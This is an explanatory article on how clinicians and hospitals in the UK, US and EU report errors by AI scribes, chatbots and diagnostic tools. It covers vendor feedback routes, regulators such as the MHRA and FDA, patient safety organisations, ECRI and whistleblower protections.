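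The system receives about 180,000 reports a year, but the inspectors searched it for any mention of AI and found none. A likely reason, according to the AI lead, is that a patient safety manager may categorise an incident by what happened to the patient and never identify the tool's role. VHA also had no label for AI-written notes, so nobody could go back and check them for errors. The inspector general does not give the search terms, and the search might have missed a report that mentioned only "Copilot". But the search also found nothing about the AI scribe that VHA was piloting with stronger safeguards, so the problem probably extended beyond the two chat tools.

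Staff were discussing the tools elsewhere, on a Microsoft Teams site called "VA GPT feedback & discussion" that had 10,997 active users and 1,303 posts and replies in 90 days. The inspector general cited these figures as a sign of the tools' popularity and did not describe what people wrote. Some posts may well have described faults, but nobody on a discussion site is required to grade the harm or investigate the cause.

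VA's classification of the tools contributed to the gap. Federal policy requires agencies to test and monitor "high-impact" AI, which includes AI used as a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect health. VA applied this label to its scribe but not to the chat tools, although most of the shared clinical prompts did a similar job. VA leaders compared the chat tools to search engines and emphasised the user's responsibility. The inspector general rejected the comparison because a search engine finds existing pages, whereas these tools write new text.

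One leader said the guidance was to "push risk management down to the lowest reasonable level". Federal policy had told agencies to remove unnecessary bureaucracy, and fully testing every prompt would have slowed clinicians' access to a useful tool. These reasons do not justify the missing category, because adding an item to a drop-down list would not delay anyone. Individual clinicians need a way to report what they find if they are expected to manage the risk.

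The inspector general made three recommendations to VHA's head, the under secretary for health:

1. Review how staff use the chat tools, define which clinical uses are permissible and who oversees them, and plan how to reduce the risks.
2. Evaluate whether the safeguards for high-impact tools such as the scribe should also apply to chat tools in clinical use.
3. Build AI monitoring into existing patient safety programmes, and make sure that staff learn to identify and report AI-related events.

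VHA agreed with the first recommendation in principle and with the other two outright, and set April 2027 as the target for all three. In response to the January memorandum, it had already given the patient safety centre a place on its AI assessment subcommittee. The centre planned to have an AI category added to the next version of the reporting system and to run a campaign encouraging staff to recognise and report AI-related events. It also wanted investigators to consider AI as a contributing factor when they look for an incident's root cause.

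VHA's planned guidance will also include penalties for inappropriate use of generative AI. These may discourage careless use, but they could also stop clinicians from reporting errors they made while using a tool in an unapproved way. VHA could reduce that risk by stating how it will treat people who report their own mistakes.

There is little public evidence of progress since June. VA OIG's web page for the review lists all three recommendations as open, which is expected before the target date. Navy Medicine's *High Reliability Newsletter* (2026) described version 2.0 of the shared reporting system in March. The new version has a single form for military and veterans' hospitals, accepts anonymous reports and adds sections on virtual health and moving patients. The newsletter does not mention AI. Neither agency appears to have announced the AI category by early December.

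Some of the people responsible have left. John Bartrum, the under secretary who signed VHA's response, resigned in July (Edwards, 2026, *VA Names Lee Payne Acting Under Secretary for Health*). VA's chief technology and AI officer had announced his departure in March (Bureaucracy Times, 2026, *The VA Said Its Chatbots Were Like Search Engines*). In September, Robles (2026) reported in *VA to gradually expand medical AI scribe following successful pilots* that the department planned to give the scribe to more clinicians. Many of them could be using it before the reporting system has a category for its errors.

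### Raising a concern about how a hospital introduces a tool

Incident forms work poorly for some concerns. Suppose a hospital starts using an AI scribe in three clinics without testing it on patients with strong accents. A doctor there may have no single error to report, and would need to persuade whoever approved the launch.

A doctor usually raises a concern first with their line manager, who can pause the tool in one clinic or take the concern to the people who bought it. In England, the doctor can also ask the clinical safety officer for the safety case and the hazard log, which should show what testing the hospital did. If nobody can produce them, the doctor has a specific failing to report. These routes are less promising when the manager championed the tool or has savings targets that depend on it.

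NHS trusts, which run hospitals in England, also have Freedom to Speak Up Guardians. A guardian listens to a staff member's concern, takes it to someone senior enough to act, and checks whether the person suffers for raising it. The guardian can generally keep the person's name confidential, but does not investigate the tool and cannot withdraw it. National figures have grouped guardians' cases under broad headings such as patient safety and bullying, so they would not show how many concerns involve AI.

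In July 2025, a government-commissioned review led by Penny Dash recommended closing the separate National Guardian's Office, which trains and supports guardians, and moving its functions elsewhere. Individual organisations would keep their guardians.

A union can raise a concern on behalf of several members, which makes it harder for a hospital to single anyone out. In Britain, union safety representatives have a legal right to be consulted about new technology, but only about its consequences for employees' health and safety. That right does not clearly cover an AI scribe that endangers patients, although it might cover the extra work of checking the scribe's drafts. A union can also accompany a member to a disciplinary or grievance hearing.

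In Great Britain, the Employment Rights Act 1996, as amended by the Public Interest Disclosure Act 1998, protects workers who disclose certain kinds of wrongdoing or danger. A disclosure qualifies if the worker reasonably believes, even if mistakenly, that it is in the public interest and tends to show, for example, a danger to someone's health or safety. An employer must not penalise a worker for the disclosure, and dismissing an employee for it is automatically unfair, however short their service.

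The protection depends on what the worker discloses and to whom. A complaint that "this scribe is unsafe" may contain too little information to qualify. A stronger disclosure would state that the hospital introduced the scribe in three clinics on Monday without a hazard log, and that two letters since then have contained wrong doses. Telling the employer is the simplest route to protection. Disclosures to a regulator on the government's list must meet a somewhat higher standard, and disclosures to the press a much higher one. Telling only a union representative may not bring the same protection as telling the employer.

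US protection depends more on the employer and the state. The Whistleblower Protection Act protects VHA staff, who are federal employees, when they disclose what they reasonably believe is a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. They can also contact the inspector general's hotline. Staff at private hospitals rely largely on state laws. California, for instance, bars health facilities from retaliating against staff who report concerns about patient care, and presumes retaliation if a facility that knows of the complaint punishes the person within 120 days. Federal labour law protects many private-sector employees who act together over working conditions, but it excludes supervisors.

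These laws mostly provide a remedy after the employer has acted, and the two sides may disagree about why it acted. *Safety warnings went unresolved during VA health record modernization, former employee claims* (Oliverio, 2026) describes a case that does not concern AI, in which a former employee alleged that the software company Oracle laid her off for warning supervisors that poor training and unresolved clinical problems could put veterans at risk. The case shows why a dated written record is useful, although the allegation does not establish that retaliation occurred. A doctor worried about an untested scribe should keep their own record of what they reported, when and to whom, without taking patients' confidential information out of the hospital.

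## Reporting to the company that makes the tool

If an AI scribe confuses "fifteen" with "fifty", a hospital can warn its doctors, change a setting or stop using the product. But usually only the vendor can correct the software, and the correction can then reach every other hospital that uses the tool. A doctor can contact the vendor through a button in the tool, a support ticket, the account manager who handles the hospital's contract, or a formal complaint.

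### Four ways to reach the vendor

Arrangements depend on the product and the contract. For the prednisolone letter, they might look like this:

| Route | What the vendor receives | Who reads it first | Whether the hospital's safety team sees it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rating or comment button | A thumbs-down and perhaps a comment; some products may attach the draft, the recording and the software version | Product staff, or nobody if software only counts the ratings | Probably not, unless the contract gives the hospital access |
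| Support ticket | A typed description, perhaps with a screenshot | A support agent | Only if the doctor or the IT department sends a copy |
| Account manager | An email or a remark in a meeting, often alongside other complaints | The manager, who may not have clinical training | Only if someone from the team attends or reads the minutes |
| Formal complaint | The product, version, date, error and possible harm | Staff who handle complaints and regulation | Likely if the team files the complaint itself |

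The feedback button takes the least time and may send the best evidence, because it can capture the draft before the hospital deletes it. But a thumbs-down without a comment could mean that the dose was wrong or that the doctor disliked the headings. The account manager has little technical detail but may be able to get a known problem prioritized, especially when a contract is due for renewal.

Under ISO 13485, the quality-management standard that many device makers follow, a complaint can be a written, electronic or spoken allegation that a device is deficient, and it needs no special form. If the scribe is a medical device, a comment such as "I said 15 mg and it wrote 50" could therefore count as a complaint, provided the product staff recognise it and pass it to the complaints team.

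Vendors often need patient data to investigate a fault, but hospitals have good reason to restrict access to it, so a doctor should not paste a patient's letter into an ordinary support email. The appointment time and the doctor's user account may be enough for the hospital's IT staff to find the draft letter and send it securely. The doctor should also file an incident report, because a message to the vendor does not warn colleagues in the next clinic.

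### Radiologists' experience of feedback buttons

Chow, Lee and Wu interviewed 16 radiologists between April and June 2024 for *How Do Radiologists Currently Monitor AI in Radiology* (2025). Ten were in Europe and six in the United States. The researchers had approached 36 people with experience of AI or an interest in it. The interviewer worked for a radiology AI company at the time and already knew nine of the participants. Ten of the 16 were not yet monitoring AI, largely because many of their projects were still in early validation.

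Some departments had an on-screen button for recording whether the radiologist agreed with the AI's result. Several participants said it was hard to get everyone to record errors consistently. One called reporting "very person dependent", since some colleagues felt motivated and others had no time. Another pointed out that vendors sell AI partly as a way to reduce radiologists' workload, but a click for every scan adds to it.

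A third participant said of the button, "that's not monitoring, that's alert reporting". The data depend on who chooses to click it, and radiologists click more often when the AI is wrong than when it is right.

Suppose a tool reads 1,000 scans and gets 40 wrong. Radiologists click "disagree" on 20 of those and "agree" on 80 of the 960 correct results. The error rate calculated from the clicks is 20%, five times the true rate of 4%. If the radiologists are busier the next month and click "disagree" only ten times, with "agree" clicks unchanged, the calculated rate falls to 11% although the tool is no better. A "disagree" click on a missed fracture is still useful because someone can investigate the case.

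Other departments collected flagged cases locally before involving the vendor. Radiologists saved them to a folder in the imaging system, or scanned a QR code and filled in a short form. Local AI leads, who had time set aside for this work, reviewed the cases, explained to colleagues what might be misleading the tool, and sent the findings to the vendor. One site sent the vendor anonymised scans by secure file transfer. With local review, the hospital learns about the fault even if the vendor never replies, but someone needs paid time to do it, and one participant had done such work unpaid.

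Vendors differed in how much they helped. One participant said the vendor had offered no suggestions for monitoring and "did not set up a feedback mechanism". They also wanted a definition of an AI adverse event and a system for reporting one to the vendor.

This evidence about in-tool feedback is thin. The interviews are more than two years old, and the participants were probably keener on AI than most of their colleagues, who may click to give feedback even less often. Chow and colleagues studied image-reading tools and did not count clicks, so their findings cannot show how many doctors comment on an ambient scribe's drafts or a chat assistant's answers, or how many comments lead to a correction. Vendors could answer both questions by publishing the number of comments per 1,000 notes, the share that concerned safety and the number that led to a change.

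### How a manufacturer handles a complaint

If the scribe also suggests diagnoses, it is a medical device in Britain. The manufacturer should then log the complaint about the prednisolone letter, look for similar ones and decide whether the complaint describes a serious incident. Broadly, a serious incident is an event that killed someone or seriously damaged their health, or could have done, and to which the device may have contributed. The manufacturer must therefore consider what might have happened if the patient had taken 50 mg a day, even though the pharmacist intervened.

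MHRA's *Guidance for manufacturers on reporting adverse incidents involving software* explains that software mostly causes harm indirectly, through a decision that someone makes or fails to make because of its output. Its examples of incidents that may be reportable include an AI tool that misses signs of a stroke on a brain image, and an AI scribe that records a consultation inaccurately because of the speaker's accent. In another example, a scribe's note includes advice that nobody gave, and the clinician does not remove it. A manufacturer therefore cannot dismiss a complaint merely because a doctor signed the note. When a user's mistake contributes to a serious incident, the MHRA expects the manufacturer to consider whether a better design or clearer instructions would make the mistake less likely.

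If the incident is serious, the manufacturer sends the MHRA an initial report by the regulator's deadline. It then sends a final report with the root cause, any similar incidents and the planned corrections, with timescales where appropriate. If it already has this information, it can combine the two reports.

Less serious complaints can also contribute to a trend report, which manufacturers must submit when incidents become significantly more frequent or more severe than a threshold they set in advance. For example, a wrong dose that a doctor corrects in seconds would not normally need a report, but it could count towards a trend if enough doctors complain about it. The MHRA also tells manufacturers to monitor social media and app-store reviews, where users may describe faults without contacting the company.

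The correction might be a software update, a new warning or a narrower description of what the tool is for. When a safety problem requires action on devices already in use, the manufacturer sends customers a field safety notice explaining the risk and what to do. The hospital must then make sure the notice reaches the people who use the scribe, not just the procurement office.

The MHRA last updated this guidance in January 2025, so its scribe examples predate the July 2026 guidance that took plain scribes out of device law. If the maker of a plain scribe received the same prednisolone complaint now, it would have no duty under that law to investigate the complaint or tell the MHRA.

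### Where the process breaks down with AI

The MHRA examined these arrangements at a simulation workshop on 4 March 2025. The workshop was part of its AI Airlock, a programme in which companies and regulators use real products to work through problems in regulating medical AI. Participants came from industry, clinical practice, regulation, law and academia. The MHRA's *Insights from the AI Airlock Simulation Workshops* summarises the discussion but does not record how many participants held each view. It is not formal policy.

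Participants said that manufacturers' surveillance tends to be limited and to react to incidents. This is a particular weakness with AI, because a tool's performance can decline without anything obvious going wrong. For example, an image-reading tool might become slightly less accurate after a hospital replaces a scanner. If the radiologists miss the extra errors too, nobody complains and the manufacturer has nothing to investigate.

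Finding the cause of a fault requires information from both the hospital, which knows whether it changed the scanner, and the manufacturer, which knows whether it changed the model. But participants reported relatively little contact after a tool went live, and hospitals and manufacturers each complained that the other did not engage. Some participants wanted a new standard for contracts under which manufacturers would work with hospitals to evaluate a product on site.

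Manufacturers may also hesitate to report to the regulator. Workshop participants suggested that some may see a report as an admission of wrongdoing or a threat to their reputation. The workshop did not measure how common this attitude is.

They also disagreed about what manufacturers should report. A manufacturer may think a fault is reportable only when the tool is consistently wrong, while a clinician may hear that any concern is worth reporting. According to the workshop report, Britain's new regulations make every erroneous result from a diagnostic device a reportable incident. A tool that is right 95% of the time would produce 50 erroneous results in every 1,000 scans, and some participants feared that the number of reports could overwhelm the system. The MHRA replied that high volume does not excuse a manufacturer from its legal duties, but offered to agree tailored arrangements with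 companies that have many incidents to report.

Automatic monitoring could find some faults without anyone reporting them. Workshop participants considered a dashboard from the company Newton's Tree, which two NHS hospitals were then testing. It tracks changes in an AI tool's outputs, how often clinicians agree with those outputs, and the quality of the tool's input data. Hospitals see their own results, while manufacturers can see anonymised data from several sites. One suggestion was that a 5% deviation from the usual pattern could prompt the manufacturer to investigate. Another was to set a low threshold for closer monitoring and a higher one for intervention.

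The dashboard does not show whether a particular result was wrong. High agreement may mean that the tool is accurate or that clinicians have stopped questioning it. The dashboard also lacked demographic data, so it could miss a decline that affected only one group of patients. Someone still has to examine individual cases, and a clinician's description of what went wrong would help.

### US certification rules on feedback

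In the United States, the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC) sets the criteria for certifying electronic record software. Certification is voluntary for developers, but hospitals need certified software to take part in some Medicare programmes. One criterion requires the software to collect users' feedback on decision support, but this requirement does not cover most of what people now call AI.

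The regulation, which ONC's *Decision support interventions* (2024) reproduces, requires certified software to let users give electronic feedback on "evidence-based" decision support. A limited group of authorised users must be able to export at least the following:

- the recommendation or alert
- the action the user took
- any feedback the user gave
- the user, date and location

With these fields, a hospital could see that doctors in one clinic had rejected the same alert 30 times in a week, even if few left a comment. The hospital can get the data without asking the vendor, but the rule does not require anyone to read it or act on it.

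ONC's *DSI Benefits for Clinicians* (2024) defines "evidence-based" decision support narrowly, as support based on rules, such as a reminder to book a follow-up appointment within 12 weeks in line with national recommendations. Software that learns relationships from data, such as a machine-learning model that predicts sepsis, is "predictive". Developers must provide exportable feedback on evidence-based tools but not on predictive ones.

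From January 2025, certified software that supplied a predictive tool had to make 31 "source attributes" available, including the developer's contact details, the tool's known risks and how the developer would monitor it. Someone investigating a missed sepsis alert could use these to find out whom to contact and what monitoring to expect. Developers also had to analyse and reduce the risks of their predictive tools.

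In December 2025, ONC proposed in the Federal Register to remove the source attributes and the risk-management requirement, and to keep the feedback requirement with only a new number. *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (Nonalgorithmic, 2026) reports that ONC finalised the removals on 26 October 2026 and that they take effect on 28 December. It mentions no change to the feedback requirement, which has probably survived in its narrow form.

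ONC argued that the attributes were a burden with little benefit. Developers had told it that most clinicians lacked the time or technical background to use them, and it knew of no public evidence that any doctor, nurse or administrator had ever opened one. Record-software companies also objected that many other firms selling similar tools did not face the same rules. The EHR Association (2026), which represents those companies, welcomed several of the final rule's changes but was still evaluating the full text.

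Nonalgorithmic counters that the attributes were mainly for the teams that buy, govern and check AI tools, as some public commenters had also argued. ONC's lack of evidence is not very persuasive either, because the attributes had been available for less than a year when it made the proposal, and hospitals have little reason to publish records of who opened them. Still, ONC had predicted large savings from better choices of AI tools and found no sign of them. Hospitals that want the same information after December will have to ask for it in their contracts, and again whenever the vendor updates the model.

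### Who pays when the tool is wrong

US record-software vendors usually leave liability with the provider through a hold-harmless clause, in which one party to a contract promises not to make the other pay for certain losses. Raj Ratwani sees the same pattern recurring with AI. According to Healthcare Innovation, he also criticised state rules that put the burden on providers, and warned that this would limit how widely hospitals adopt the technology.

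Such a clause can weaken the vendor's incentive to act on a report. If the scribe writes the wrong dose and the hospital pays the patient's claim, the vendor saves little by preventing another such error. A crash that annoys every doctor may threaten the contract's renewal, so the vendor has a stronger commercial reason to fix the crash first. Ratwani did not compare how quickly vendors correct faults under different contracts, so the size of this effect is uncertain.

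Vendors have other reasons to act. They can lose customers, and a private contract does not cancel a manufacturer's duties to the device regulator. An independent legal expert at the Airlock workshop suggested that manufacturers could be liable for harm involving their AI products. The MHRA adds in its account that this possibility may encourage them to monitor more actively.

There is also a reasonable case for limiting vendors' liability. The vendor does not examine the patient, choose the hospital's settings or decide how carefully a doctor checks a draft. A hospital might use a tool on patients the maker did not design it for, or delay an important update. Some workshop participants argued that manufacturers may be unable to deal fully with certain risks before a tool reaches the hospital, and that the hospital has to help manage them. Unlimited liability could also raise prices and drive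 out small companies. It might even make vendors less open about faults, since they would expect to pay for each one they admitted.

Ratwani favours shared responsibility, in which whoever contributes to a safety problem is accountable for it. A contract could, for example, make the vendor liable for model faults that it knew about and failed to correct within an agreed time, and the hospital liable for poor training or unsafe settings. A dated complaint would then have legal weight, because it would show when the vendor learned of the fault. The contract could also require the vendor to send the hospital's safety team a copy of every comment about a possible risk to patients.

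Hospitals might ask for something in return for their staff's work. Two of the radiologists whom Chow and colleagues interviewed thought vendors should compensate providers for performance data, perhaps through a discount or paid research time. A discount would need careful wording, because hospitals might send many trivial reports if they earned money for each one, or keep quiet about a serious fault if they risked losing the discount.

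## Reporting to regulators and national safety organisations

A vendor usually hears only about faults in its own product, and may have commercial reasons to play them down. A device regulator can compare reports from many hospitals and make the vendor investigate, but generally only if the product is legally a medical device. Voluntary safety organisations accept reports about a wider range of tools, though they can only recommend changes.

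### The Yellow Card scheme

The MHRA's Yellow Card scheme began as a way to report side effects of medicines and now also covers medical devices. Anyone can use it, including patients, and its home page lists software, apps and artificial intelligence.

MHRA's *Electronic Prescribing and Medicines Administration Systems* announced a separate reporting form for software in January 2023. The agency was working at the time with makers of hospital prescribing software, after a child received ten times the intended dose of an anticoagulant. To reach the form, the reporter picks "standalone software and medical device apps" from a drop-down menu, so a radiologist with a complaint about an AI tool has to realise that this option covers it.

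Reporting a problem with a device can take more effort than reporting a side effect. According to the MHRA's *The Yellow Card scheme*, clinicians can report suspected side effects from inside several record systems, including EMIS and SystmOne, which many GPs use. For devices, the MHRA directs them to the Yellow Card scheme and asks them to follow their organisation's device policy.

No general law obliges British hospitals to report device problems to the MHRA. In guidance for organisations that adopt digital tools, MHRA officials call reporting best practice and "an essential activity". Doctors, however, have a professional duty under the General Medical Council's *Good practice in proposing, prescribing, providing and managing medicines and devices* to report device incidents that put, or could put, anyone's safety at risk. They must report to the organisation's device safety lead, if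 it has one, and to the national body. The duty covers incidents involving human error, so a doctor who signed a faulty letter should still report the device that drafted it.

The MHRA encourages hospitals to apply the same test as manufacturers, which has three criteria:

1. An event has happened, or testing or other evidence has revealed something that could lead to one.
2. The reporter suspects that the device contributed.
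3. The event led to death or a serious deterioration in someone's health, or might have done.

Suppose the scribe that wrote 50 mg of prednisolone instead of 15 mg also suggests diagnoses, which makes it a device. The letter meets the first two criteria. It arguably meets the third, because several weeks on more than three times the intended steroid dose could seriously harm some patients, for example by raising a diabetic patient's blood sugar. As with manufacturers' reports, the pharmacist's intervention does not change this. A hospital that found the same fault by playing recorded consultations to the scribe could also report it, because test results count under the first criterion.

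The same guidance also gives a broader definition that includes any wrong or delayed diagnosis and treatment. A short delay in diagnosing a minor rash would fit that definition but not meet the third criterion. A clinician who reports anything that could seriously harm the next patient will satisfy the three criteria, but may not satisfy the 2025 request, covered by Pulse, to report all suspected inaccuracies.

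Clinicians should report as soon as possible, with no fixed number of days. Manufacturers should notify the MHRA as soon as they learn that their software may have contributed to a reportable incident, using an online portal called MORE, according to the AI and Digital Regulations Service's *Identifying adverse incidents for Software as a Medical Device*. The regulations that took effect in June 2025 set outer limits for manufacturers:

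- two days for a serious public health threat
- ten days for a death or an unanticipated serious deterioration in health
- 15 days for other serious incidents

The MHRA, the manufacturer or a medical specialist may investigate, depending on how serious the problem is. The MHRA records the report even if nobody investigates. It also asks the hospital to notify the manufacturer, so a Yellow Card report does not replace a complaint to the manufacturer. For medicines, the agency publishes interactive listings of suspected reactions to each drug. Its guidance mentions no equivalent for devices, which makes it harder for a radiologist to find out whether colleagues elsewhere have reported the same image-reading tool.

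The MHRA tells people not to throw away or repair a device that was involved in an incident. That works for a broken pump, but a vendor may update cloud software before anyone investigates the fault. Saving the original output is the closest a clinician can come to preserving the software as it was.

### AI tools that the Yellow Card scheme does not cover

The scheme covers medical devices, and under the MHRA's July 2026 guidance, scribes that only transcribe or summarise fall outside it. This is true even when a fault is dangerous. According to the MHRA, unintended outputs do not by themselves give a product a new intended purpose, so a summarising scribe that invents a diagnosis is still not a device. The same reasoning applies to a general chatbot that a doctor uses to choose a drug, unless the company promotes it for medical use.

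In England, hospital staff can still report harm or a near miss involving these tools to LFPSE through their hospital's own system, but NHS England, which runs LFPSE, does not have a device regulator's powers over the vendor. A fault in a plain scribe can therefore be recorded in a national database while nobody who could make the company correct it is told.

A clinician who is unsure whether an AI scribe is a medical device can reasonably send a Yellow Card anyway. The MHRA is better placed to decide, and it would want to know if a scribe that was only supposed to write notes had started suggesting diagnoses after an update.

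### Scotland and Northern Ireland

In Scotland, staff report device incidents to the Incident Reporting and Investigation Centre (IRIC), which the MHRA and the General Medical Council call the Health Facilities Scotland reporting system. NHS National Services Scotland's *An introduction to IRIC and reporting adverse incidents* makes everyone responsible for reporting, first in their employer's system and then in IRIC's. Staff must email IRIC for an account before they can file a report, which is inconvenient for someone who has just noticed a fault between patients.

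IRIC sorts the reports by priority, coordinates investigations and tells the MHRA about device incidents. Whatever priority it gives a report, IRIC also recommends complaining to the supplier and sending IRIC a copy of the reply, according to NHS National Services Scotland's *IRIC adverse incident report form*. This lets someone outside the hospital see how the supplier responded. Private facilities with private clients report to the MHRA and the Care Inspectorate instead.

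Besides medical devices, IRIC's remit includes laboratory tests, buildings, social care equipment and protective equipment, according to NHS National Services Scotland's *IRIC Annual Report 2025-26* (2026). A plain scribe does not obviously belong in any of these groups, so the local incident system is the safer choice for reporting problems with one.

Staff in Northern Ireland used to report to the Northern Ireland Adverse Incident Centre, but its name and function changed on 1 August 2025, according to the Northern Ireland Department of Health's *Reporting Adverse Incidents* (2025). Clinicians now follow their organisation's procedures for reporting to the Yellow Card scheme, and patients report to the scheme directly, according to the department's *MDES Adverse Event Reporting* (2025). The General Medical Council's guidance and the MHRA's 2023 notice about the software form still refer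 to the old centre.

EU device law applies in Northern Ireland. The MHRA's July 2026 guidance covers only Great Britain, so it does not settle whether a summarising scribe is a medical device in a Belfast hospital.

### What the national commission recommended

People who gave evidence to the National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare complained of underreporting, inconsistent reports and low awareness of the Yellow Card scheme, according to HTN's *National Commission into AI regulation highlights shared accountability, post-market surveillance, innovation* (2026). They also wanted clearer communication when things go wrong.

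The commission published its recommendations on 10 September 2026. In HTN's summary, those on reporting include:

- improving the Yellow Card scheme and the sharing of safety information
- more regular reports on how AI devices perform
- a process for manufacturers to report declining performance and emerging risks
- fines for manufacturers that break the rules

Reports of declining performance could reveal the kind of gradual deterioration that produces no obvious incident, before anyone links it to an injured patient.

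The government accepted all 44 recommendations on 6 October, in MHRA's *Government Response to the National Commission's Recommendations* (2026), and set out initial priorities and next steps. Acceptance does not by itself change the reporting form or anyone's legal duties. The measures HTN describes apply mainly to manufacturers and regulators, and do not include a new legal duty for hospitals to report.

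### Reports to the US Food and Drug Administration

American clinicians and patients may report a device problem to the FDA through MedWatch, its voluntary reporting programme. They do not have to prove that the device was at fault, and they can ask the FDA not to give their name to the manufacturer. Hospitals and manufacturers have legal duties under federal device-reporting rules:

| Who must report | What | To whom | Deadline |
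|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital | A death that a device may have caused or contributed to | FDA and manufacturer | 10 working days |
| Hospital | A serious injury that a device may have caused or contributed to | Manufacturer, or FDA if the manufacturer is unknown | 10 working days |
| Manufacturer | A death, a serious injury, or a malfunction likely to lead to either if it happened again | FDA | 30 calendar days |
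| Manufacturer | An event that calls for action to prevent an unreasonable risk of substantial harm | FDA | 5 working days |

A serious injury is one that threatens life, causes permanent damage or needs treatment to prevent permanent damage. Nursing homes, outpatient surgery centres and outpatient clinics have the same duties as hospitals. Physicians' offices do not, so a family doctor in a small practice may have no legal duty to report even a death.

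Suppose an AI tool that checks brain scans fails to mark a bleed, the radiologist misses it too, and the patient dies. The hospital has ten working days to report the death, counted from when its medical staff learn of facts that reasonably suggest a reportable event. The ten days can therefore start when the radiologist learns those facts, even if the risk management office has heard nothing. If the patient survives with permanent paralysis, the hospital has to tell only the manufacturer, and the FDA depends on the manufacturer to pass the report on. If the radiologist spots the bleed in time, the hospital has no duty to tell the manufacturer or the FDA.

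In that last case the manufacturer may still have to report a malfunction, if it hears about the miss. US rules define a malfunction as a failure to meet the device's performance specifications or otherwise perform as intended. This definition is hard to apply to AI. If the label states that the tool detects 95% of bleeds, the manufacturer could argue that a single miss is within specification. It would still have to report a death or serious injury to which the tool may have contributed, but the argument could keep many near misses out of the FDA's data. Reports from radiologists could help show whether the true detection rate had fallen below 95%.

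These duties do not cover decision-support software that meets all four legal conditions for exemption, or basic AI scribes and general chatbots with no medical purpose. Someone could still report a chatbot's error on a MedWatch form, but the FDA would have little authority over the product.

### The replacement of MAUDE

The FDA has long published device reports in MAUDE, a database that anyone can search by product or manufacturer. A hospital considering an AI tool that reads medical images could look there for earlier complaints. A report in MAUDE does not establish that the device caused the harm described, and the person reporting may not mention that the product uses AI.

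In 2026 the FDA began moving its separate databases into one, the Adverse Event Monitoring System (AEMS). FDA officials describe it as a single platform for medicines, vaccines, devices, food and other products, with more consistent data. It launched on 11 March without device reports, and the FDA scheduled MAUDE's replacement for May. On 7 May, Boldrick and Fitzgerald (2026) still described the change as planned. By 4 June, *FDA Adverse Event Monitoring System (AEMS)* (Chen, 2026) described AEMS as having replaced MAUDE.

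The move to a new database changes some of the codes in manufacturers' electronic device reports, according to Morgan Lewis' *Adverse Events Centralized* (2026). The law firm also expects near real-time data and better analysis. If device reports appear sooner, hospitals could learn of a faulty update while they are still using it. But the move does not extend the legal duties to plain scribes or require hospitals to report near misses.

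### Patient Safety Organizations

A Patient Safety Organization (PSO) collects and analyses safety reports from hospitals and other healthcare providers. Congress created the PSO system in 2005 because hospitals feared that a candid account of an error would be used in a malpractice case. Participation is voluntary under federal law, and reports have no national deadline.

A hospital normally signs a contract with a PSO and sends it reports from its own incident system, so a nurse who files an ordinary incident report may be contributing to a PSO without knowing it. The law does not limit reports to medical devices, so a PSO can examine a dangerous chatbot answer or a wrong dose from a basic AI scribe. It can also compare cases from several hospitals and advise them all how to prevent the error.

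Federal law makes material that a hospital prepares for a patient safety organisation (PSO) privileged and confidential, with some exceptions, so a patient's lawyer generally cannot obtain the hospital's analysis of why a doctor overlooked a wrong dose. The lawyer can still obtain the patient's medical record, and the hospital cannot avoid a mandatory report to the FDA or a state by sending the information to a PSO. The law also bars employers from punishing staff who report in good faith to a PSO, or to their employer so that the information can go to one.

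Confidentiality encourages reports but also limits what outsiders can learn from them. A hospital that belongs to a different PSO may not hear about a fault in an AI scribe unless someone publishes a summary without identifying details. A PSO also cannot order the vendor to correct the software. A serious fault may therefore need a second report to the vendor, and to the FDA if the tool is a device.

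### The Joint Commission guidance

In September 2025 the Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI, which develops standards for medical AI, published joint guidance, *Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare*. One of its seven elements, as listed in VA OIG's report on the veterans' health service, is voluntary, blinded reporting of AI-related safety events. The others include monitoring AI tools after launch and training staff.

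Blinded reporting means removing details that identify the people and organisations involved before others see the report. The guidance encourages hospitals to report through existing channels, such as patient safety organisations (PSOs), and does not create a national AI incident database. It covers AI tools whether or not they are medical devices. Hospitals do not have to follow it to be accredited, and it sets no reporting deadline comparable to the FDA's.

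The two organisations argue that voluntary reporting would "reduce the potential for stifling regulatory burden" and let hospitals learn from one another. *Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare* also treats AI problems as patient safety events, according to *Part 6 of the “Preparing for Joint Commission AI Certification” series*, a blog post that quotes the guidance. If an AI scribe recorded a wrong dose, for example, the hospital would investigate the causes rather than leave the error as an IT help desk ticket.

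A voluntary system is quicker to set up than a legal duty and can include software that no device regulator oversees. But hospitals with good safety teams are likely to contribute most, so the fewest reports may come from places where AI has the weakest oversight. Removing identifying details from reports can also hide information that investigators need. If five reports describe the same wrong dose but omit the hospital, product and version, nobody can tell whether one faulty update caused them all. Removing the names of people and hospitals but keeping the product and version would avoid most of this problem.

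### ECRI's Problem Reporting Network

ECRI, a patient safety nonprofit, has run a free and confidential Problem Reporting Network for medical devices and technology since 1972. In August 2026 it added an explicit route for reporting suspected AI errors, incorrect outputs and unsafe behaviour. Clinicians can report directly, without the hospital contract they would normally need to report to a patient safety organisation (PSO). The route covers any AI tool used in patient care, including scribes and chatbots, and there is no legal deadline for reporting.

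ECRI's clinical and engineering experts triage and investigate each submission, then tell the reporter what they found. A clinician who reports to LFPSE does not get this feedback. If ECRI finds a safety risk, it issues a hazard report with recommendations and informs manufacturers, healthcare providers and regulators. ECRI also uses the submissions to help compile its annual lists of technology hazards.

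ECRI knows who sent the report, so its investigators can ask the sender for the draft note or the software version. It cannot force a vendor to hand over technical records or withdraw a product. A report to ECRI does not fulfil a hospital's legal duties, and ECRI encourages hospitals to also use PSOs and the required state and federal channels. It runs a PSO jointly with the Institute for Safe Medication Practices, which has gathered more than eight million safety reports.

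ECRI is probably the most useful national route for an American doctor reporting a fault in a plain AI scribe, because it accepts the report and promises an answer. But its AI reporting route is only a few months old, and ECRI has not yet shown how quickly its experts can investigate AI faults or how often vendors follow their advice.

### Medical device reports in the European Union

The EU's Medical Device Regulation requires manufacturers to report serious incidents to the national authority where the incident happened. Its definition of a serious incident is close to the British one, and the deadlines are the same. A manufacturer that is unsure whether an incident is reportable must still report it within the deadline.

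The regulation requires member states to encourage and enable hospitals and clinicians to report, but it does not itself make reporting compulsory for them. Some national laws go further. Germany requires professional users of devices to report suspected serious incidents to the federal authority without delay, and France has a similar duty. A radiologist's legal duty to report a fault may therefore depend on which EU country they work in.

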